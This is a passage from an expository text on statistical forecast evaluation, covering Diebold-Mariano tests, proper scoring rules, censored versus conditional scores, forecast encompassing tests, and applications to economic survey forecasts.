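d_1 + … + d_n = Σ log[b_t(Y_t)/a_t(Y_t)],

which is the log of the likelihood ratio. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of testing, concerns a choice between two fully specified distributions. It states that no test of a given size has more power than one that rejects when this ratio exceeds a constant. So if one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the lemma favours the logarithmic score.

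The DM test differs from this ideal because it has to estimate its critical value, so its size may be wrong, and because it has a different null hypothesis. The lemma's null is that A's forecasts are the true distribution, in which case μ is negative unless B's forecasts are identical to A's.

Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. In the rain example where A says 0.5 and B says 0.7 or 0.3, d_t takes only two values under any rule, so every test amounts to counting the days when B is on the right side of one half. To break even, B needs 60 such days in 100 under the Brier score and 60.3 under the logarithmic score. For 80 per cent power, a one-sided test needs about 130 days of forecasts under the Brier score and 138 under the logarithmic score.

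Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 records to see whether weighted rules help detect differences in the tails. The outcomes were independent and standard normal, and the rival forecast was a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. They chose the record length so that five outcomes were expected below the threshold, so each record had 10 outcomes for a threshold of 0 and 100 for −1.64. In their plots of rejection rates, the weighted tests seemed to gain power as the threshold moved into the tail, but the ordinary logarithmic score was competitive on the same records. In one-sided tests with low thresholds, the logarithmic score had much more power than the weighted rules and came close to the theoretical maximum.

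They then tried a design that should have favoured weighted rules, with 100 outcomes per record and a two-sided 5 per cent test. The true distribution was either the standard normal or a heavy-tailed distribution that matched it below zero but followed a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom above zero. One forecast was an equal mixture of these two distributions, and the other was whichever of them was not the true one. By Nau's result, the mixture was therefore better under every proper rule.

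When the truth was normal, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored logarithmic score favoured the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the truth was heavy-tailed, their correct rejections fell towards zero and they wrongly favoured the normal forecast more often. At a threshold of 4, for example, about 45 per cent of heavy-tailed records contain no outcome above the threshold. In those records, the score difference is the same every day and favours the forecast with less probability in the tail. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this preference for light tails also explains the good results when the truth was normal.

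### Censoring

*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, working paper 2025, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026) generalises the censored logarithmic score. The analyst chooses a region of interest and replaces every outcome outside it with a single label, "elsewhere". Each forecast keeps its density inside the region and assigns its remaining probability to the label. The analyst can then apply a strictly proper rule that can handle such a label. For the CRPS, the analyst replaces the label with a suitable number, such as the region's boundary. If the region is a single tail, the result is the threshold-weighted CRPS.

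A common alternative is to condition on the region by rescaling each density to integrate to 1 there. The resulting score does not depend on how much probability each forecaster gave the region. If A gives a 2 per cent chance of more than 30 mm of rain and B gives 20 per cent, but their densities have the same shape above 30 mm, they receive the same conditional score.

De Punder and colleagues prove a local version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The null hypothesis is that A's densities are correct inside the region on every date, and the alternative is that B's are. Neither hypothesis specifies anything outside the region. Whatever the distribution is there, the most powerful test rejects the null when the sum of the censored logarithmic score differences exceeds a constant. The corresponding test with conditional scores does not have this property.

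This is consistent with Lerch and colleagues' results. Outcomes outside the region also help to identify a forecast that is correct everywhere, so ignoring them wastes information, but they can mislead if the forecasts are correct only inside the region. The local lemma still requires one forecast to be exactly right in the region. De Punder and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no most powerful test for the usual DM null, under which both forecasts may be equally wrong.

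They therefore compared power in simulations, with 10,000 records per setting and one-sided 5 per cent tests. When the comparison was between a normal and a Student t distribution, with 20 outcomes expected in the left tail, the censored logarithmic score generally had the highest power. Conditional scores had much less power far into the tail. Adding a separate score for the probability of the region, as Hajo Holzmann and Bernhard Klar had proposed, recovered most of the lost power.

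The contrast was greatest for two Laplace distributions, which have exponential tails, centred at −1 and 1. If both had a scale of 1, the first would give 7.4 times as much probability as the second to any region below −1, but their shapes there would be identical, so conditional scores could not distinguish them. De Punder and colleagues instead set the scales to 1 and 1.1. For thresholds below −1, censoring increased power enormously, while tests with conditional scores favoured the wrong forecast in up to 10 per cent of records.

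They also applied the rules to share returns, US inflation and Dutch temperatures, each time starting with six forecasting methods and eliminating those that were significantly worse. On average, conditional scores left 1.82 times as many methods as censored scores did. With Holzmann and Klar's additions, they left 1.18 to 1.32 times as many. A shorter list is better only if the eliminated methods really are worse. The simulations support this, but it can't be confirmed from the real data.

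### When logarithmic scores are too variable

The logarithmic score is sensitive to unlikely outcomes, which can make the normal approximation unreliable. Under a standard normal forecast, an outcome y adds y²/2 to the penalty, so an outcome of 6 adds 18. In the rain example, B would need about 220 days to gain that much. If the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with k degrees of freedom and the rival forecast has similarly heavy tails, d_t has finite moments only of order below k/2.

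With five degrees of freedom, the variance is finite, but Ibragimov's theorem requires the mixing coefficients to fall faster than k^(−5), where k is now the lag. With four, the variance is infinite and the theorem does not apply. With three, the DM statistic does not approach a normal distribution even if the days are independent.

The CRPS avoids this problem for two fixed forecasts with finite means. If X is a random draw from A's distribution and X′ is one from B's, their distances from the outcome differ by at most |X − X′|, so d_t is bounded however extreme the outcome. This may partly explain why the CRPS correctly favoured the mixture more often than the logarithmic score did in Lerch and colleagues' heavy-tailed simulation. The outcomes in that simulation had the tail of a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the logarithmic score differences had infinite variance.

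## Can the forecaster with the worse score still know something the other does not?

The DM test helps someone choose between two forecasters. Someone who can see both forecasts doesn't have to choose, and may gain by combining them even if B scores worse than A. In the rain example, when B exaggerates to 0.95 or 0.05, its expected Brier score is 0.2725, which is worse than A's 0.25, but only B sees the signal.

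A *encompasses* B if combining B's forecast with A's is no better than using A's alone. The review *Forecasting* (2020) presents tests of encompassing as an alternative to tests of accuracy. Encompassing tests come closer to measuring whether B has information that A lacks.

### The best weight

Consider the combination A + λ(B − A), leaving out the time subscripts. It equals A's forecast when λ = 0, B's when λ = 1 and the simple average when λ = ½. Its expected Brier score is

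E(Y − A)² − 2λ E[(Y − A)(B − A)] + λ² E(B − A)².

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight on B:

λ* = E[(Y − A)(B − A)] / E(B − A)².

If the forecasts ever differ, the denominator is positive, so λ = 0 is best exactly when the product (Y − A)(B − A) has mean zero. To test this, the analyst runs the DM procedure on the product instead of d_t, and the same limit theorems and variance estimates apply. If the two forecasts are always identical, the statistic is again zero divided by zero.

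For the B who says 0.95 or 0.05, the product is 0.225 on the 70 per cent of days when B is on the right side of one half and −0.225 on the others. Its mean is 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.09. The mean of (B − A)² is 0.45² = 0.2025, so the best weight is 0.09/0.2025, or about 0.44. With that weight, the combined forecast is 0.7 or 0.3, which is the ideal forecast, and it scores 0.21.

| B's forecasts | μ | Mean product | Best weight on B | Score of the combination |
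|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | −0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

If B is right on 70 of 100 independent days, the encompassing statistic is 4.4 in every row, because exaggeration multiplies the product's mean and standard deviation by the same factor. The DM statistic falls from 2.18 in the first row to −0.55 in the last. A one-sided encompassing test needs about 33 days to detect the signal with 80 per cent power. The DM test needs about 130, even when B does not exaggerate.

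The two tests are closely related. Under the Brier score, d_t is twice the product minus (B − A)², so

λ* = ½ + μ / (2E(B − A)²).

If two different forecasts have equal expected scores, each therefore gets a weight of one half. A can encompass B only if B's expected score is worse than A's by E(B − A)², so B always adds something when it scores better than A.

### Information or recalibration?

If the roles are swapped, so that A says 0.95 or 0.05 and B always says 0.5, the best weight on B is 0.56 and the combination again scores 0.21. But B's forecast contains no information about the day's weather. Mixing it in only moves A's overconfident forecasts closer to 0.5, which A could have done without B.

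A positive weight is therefore evidence of information only if A is auto-calibrated. In that case A's error has mean zero given A's forecast, so the mean product is zero for any B that depends only on A's forecast.

The economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller avoided part of this problem by estimating more coefficients. In a working paper, Fair and Shiller (1987), in *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation*, and in its published version, Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, they regressed outcomes on both forecasts and a constant:

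Y = a + βA + γB + u.

The constant and β recalibrate A's forecast, and γ measures what B's forecast adds. If γ = 0, B's forecast contains no linear information beyond the constant and A's forecast. A forecaster who always says 0.5 adds nothing, because the regression already has a constant.

Before Fair and Shiller, Charles Nelson published an early example of such a regression in 1972, and Yock Chong and David Hendry developed an encompassing test in 1986. Fair and Shiller objected to the common practice of making the two weights sum to one. If both forecasts are noise, for instance, both weights should be zero.

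Forecasters with separate signals provide another reason. Suppose the same two well-calibrated forecasters, whose signals are independent given whether it rained, now say 0.7 or 0.3 (A) and 0.6 or 0.4 (B). If the weights must sum to one, the best weight on B is 0.18, and the combination scores 0.2085, barely better than A's 0.21. The unrestricted regression gives A a weight of 0.97 and B a weight of 0.85, and scores 0.2029. When both forecasters lean towards rain, the regression gives the correct probability of 0.78, which is higher than any average of 0.7 and 0.6.

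Weights can also be negative. A companion paper, *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (Fair and Shiller, 1988), compared forecasts of US output growth over 40 quarters. For one quarter ahead, a survey of forecasters had a weight of 2.36 and the commercial forecaster Data Resources had a weight of −1.25, which was significantly different from zero. The survey came out later in the quarter, and Fair and Shiller suggest that only some of its respondents had used the latest news. If a third had, the survey would have moved only a third of the way from the old forecast to the new one. A weight of 3 on the survey and −2 on the old forecast would then give the new forecast.

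Fair's own model contained information that the survey lacked when forecasting four quarters ahead, with a t-statistic of 4.94. The regression could not separate the contributions of Data Resources and its rival Wharton Econometric because their forecasts were too similar.

### What the European survey shows

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold showed in 1998 that one can test encompassing for point forecasts within the DM framework. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2023), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, extended this to forecasts that give probabilities to bins. If a_k and b_k are the two forecasters' probabilities for bin k, and y_k is 1 for the bin where the outcome fell and 0 for the others, the product becomes

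Σ (y_k − a_k)(b_k − a_k),

where the sum runs over the bins. For the ranked probability score, cumulative probabilities replace the bin probabilities.

They applied both tests to 80 quarters of the European Central Bank's survey, with the survey as A and simple benchmarks as B. In the table, a positive accuracy statistic indicates that the survey forecast better than the benchmark, while a positive encompassing statistic indicates that adding the benchmark would improve the survey's forecasts. With fixed-smoothing critical values, each one-sided test rejects at the 5 per cent level when its statistic exceeds about 1.87.

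| Forecast | Benchmark | Accuracy | Encompassing | Weight on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 year ahead | Normal fitted to past data | 5.01 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Unemployment, 1 year ahead | Previous survey | 5.42 | −4.18 | 0 |
| Output growth, 2 years ahead | Uniform | −1.11 | 2.75 | 0.80 |
| Output growth, 2 years ahead | Normal fitted to past data | −1.39 | 2.69 | 0.95 |
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | Uniform | 0.90 | 3.48 | 0.38 |

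For output growth two years ahead, the survey's average score was 1.85 and the fitted normal distribution's was 1.57. The accuracy test found no significant difference between them, but it probably had little power because the score differences had an autocorrelation of 0.82. The encompassing test rejected its null hypothesis, and the best combination gave the survey almost no weight.

The inflation result is harder to interpret as evidence of extra information. The uniform benchmark spreads its probability evenly between the lowest and highest past values, and it scored slightly worse than the survey (1.18 against 1.10). It is unlikely to contain information that some 60 institutions lack. More plausibly, the survey's distributions were too narrow or badly centred, and mixing in a flat distribution partly corrected them.

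The statistic for the previous unemployment survey is negative. Coroneo and colleagues allow only weights between 0 and 1, so they set the old survey's weight to zero and conclude that it adds nothing. Their averages imply an unrestricted weight of roughly −0.6. By Fair and Shiller's reasoning, this would mean that forecasters revised their views in the right direction but not far enough, which someone could exploit by comparing the two surveys. However, the restriction has a practical purpose, because negative weights can produce negative probabilities.

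In the 2022 version of the paper, Coroneo and colleagues also report results for the Brier score. For output growth one year ahead, the survey was significantly more accurate than a random walk (accuracy statistic 1.99) but did not encompass it (encompassing statistic 2.50), and the best weight on the random walk was 0.25. For unemployment two years ahead, the accuracy statistic was only 0.05, while the encompassing statistic was 3.13. The best weight was 0.49, close to the 0.5 that equal scores imply.

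### How far ahead do forecasts contain information?

The simplest benchmark is the outcome's long-run mean, and a forecast that adds nothing to it is useless. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed two tests of the null hypothesis that a point forecast adds nothing to this mean. They applied the tests one horizon at a time until they could no longer reject the hypothesis.

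Their first test compares squared errors. Since the long-run mean is unknown, the benchmark A is the average outcome Ȳ over the evaluation period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. If B has no information and simply forecasts the true mean m, then

d_1 + … + d_n = −n(Ȳ − m)²,

which is never positive, because Ȳ minimises the squared error in that sample. The DM statistic converges to −|Z|/2, where Z is standard normal, so a test that rejects above 1.645 would almost never give a false positive and would have little power. Breitung and Knüppel instead double the statistic and reject if it exceeds −0.063. Even a tiny deficit then counts as evidence of information.

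This threshold is sensitive to small estimation errors. With 200 observations for the initial estimation and 50 forecasts, the modified test rejected a true null hypothesis in 11 per cent of simulated records instead of the intended 5 per cent.

The second test is an encompassing test with the mean as forecaster A. It regresses the outcome on a constant and the forecast and checks whether the slope is positive. It rejected a true null in 2.4 per cent of the same records. In another simulation the forecast was informative, and the ordinary DM test detected that 12 per cent of the time, the modified test 72 per cent and the encompassing test 61 per cent.

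They applied the tests to average forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters, for the G7 countries and the euro area. The samples covered up to 79 quarters between 1996 and 2016. The table gives the median number of quarters ahead for which the forecasts were informative. Zero means they were informative only for the current quarter.

| Variable | Modified DM test | Encompassing test |
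|---|---|---|
| Quarterly output growth | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumer prices, change over a year | 3 | 3 |
| Quarterly growth in private consumption | 0.5 | 3 |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 | 2 |

Breitung and Knüppel conclude that the forecasts are barely informative beyond two to four quarters. Even the three quarters for inflation are weak evidence of foresight, because a yearly change includes price changes that have already happened. A forecaster who knows the latest figures should produce informative forecasts about three quarters ahead without any foresight.

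The two tests' results differ most for consumption. In the United Kingdom, the modified DM test detected no information even about the current quarter, but the encompassing test detected it up to three quarters ahead. Breitung and Knüppel suspect that the forecasts were biased. A constant bias increases the mean squared error but doesn't change the regression's slope, because the intercept absorbs it.

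Both tests can understate how far ahead forecasters have information, because weak information may go undetected and the procedure stops at the first horizon where a test fails to reject. The results also depend on the period. With the quarters affected by Japan's large, pre-announced rises in value-added tax included, inflation forecasts there were informative at all six horizons. The tests cover only forecasts of the mean, so a forecaster could still know whether the coming year is unusually uncertain.

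### Comparing the amount of information

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate each forecast separately with a linear regression and split its average score into

miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

*Miscalibration* is the amount by which recalibration improves the score. *Discrimination* is the recalibrated forecast's advantage over the best constant forecast, and *uncertainty* is that constant forecast's score. In the rain example, B's discrimination is 0.04 no matter how much B exaggerates.

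In a comparison of US inflation forecasts by professionals and consumers, the professionals had better average scores, but the differences were typically not significant. The two groups were similarly well calibrated, but their discrimination differed significantly, as one would expect if professionals use more information. The DM test may have failed to detect this difference because it combines calibration and discrimination, which adds noise when only one differs.

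Two forecasters can discriminate equally well even though each has information that would improve the other's forecast, as may happen when two analysts follow different markets. Only a test that uses both forecasts together can detect this.

### When a linear weight misleads

A test that uses a single weight can miss information in B's forecasts. Suppose that half of all days are windy, and that B's signal works normally on windy days and in reverse on calm ones, but B always reads it the same way. The product averages 0.04 on windy days and −0.04 on calm days, so its mean is zero. A therefore encompasses B by the linear definition, yet someone who knows whether each day is windy could use B's forecasts to score 0.21 every day.

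*Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) gives a general definition of encompassing that allows nonlinear combinations of forecasts. For probabilities, a natural choice is to combine log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. If it rains on half of all days and two calibrated forecasters have signals that are independent given the outcome, the sum of their log-odds is exactly the log-odds of rain given both forecasts. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses log-odds in a probit regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to test whether benchmark recession forecasts add anything to its own.

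More flexible combinations bring the opposite danger, because an analyst who fits and scores them on the same data can find information where there is none. Suppose A always forecasts 0.5, and B forecasts 0.7 or 0.3 at random. Fitting a weight to B, or to any other worthless predictor, improves the score on the data used and, on average, worsens it by the same amount on new days. With 100 days of data, the average apparent gain is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, the same as the gain from a real signal that moves the chance of rain to 0.55 or 0.45.

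The same problem affects estimates of discrimination. Dimitriadis and Puke prove that their estimate can't be negative, because a regression that can fit a constant can't score worse than a constant on the data used to fit it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recalibrates with isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing curve, and its estimate can't be negative either. If B's random forecasts took a different value every day, isotonic regression would give them a discrimination of about 0.010 on average over 100 days, four times the figure from linear regression. Dimitriadis and Puke chose linear regression partly to limit such overfitting.

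Fair and Shiller guarded against a related error by excluding forecasts from models fitted to the outcomes they were forecasting. A model with as many coefficients as observations would fit perfectly and receive a weight of one, even if it were worthless. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend using held-out data for recalibration. An analyst could likewise fit the weight on the first half of the record and compare the combination with A on the second half, though this leaves only half the data for the test.
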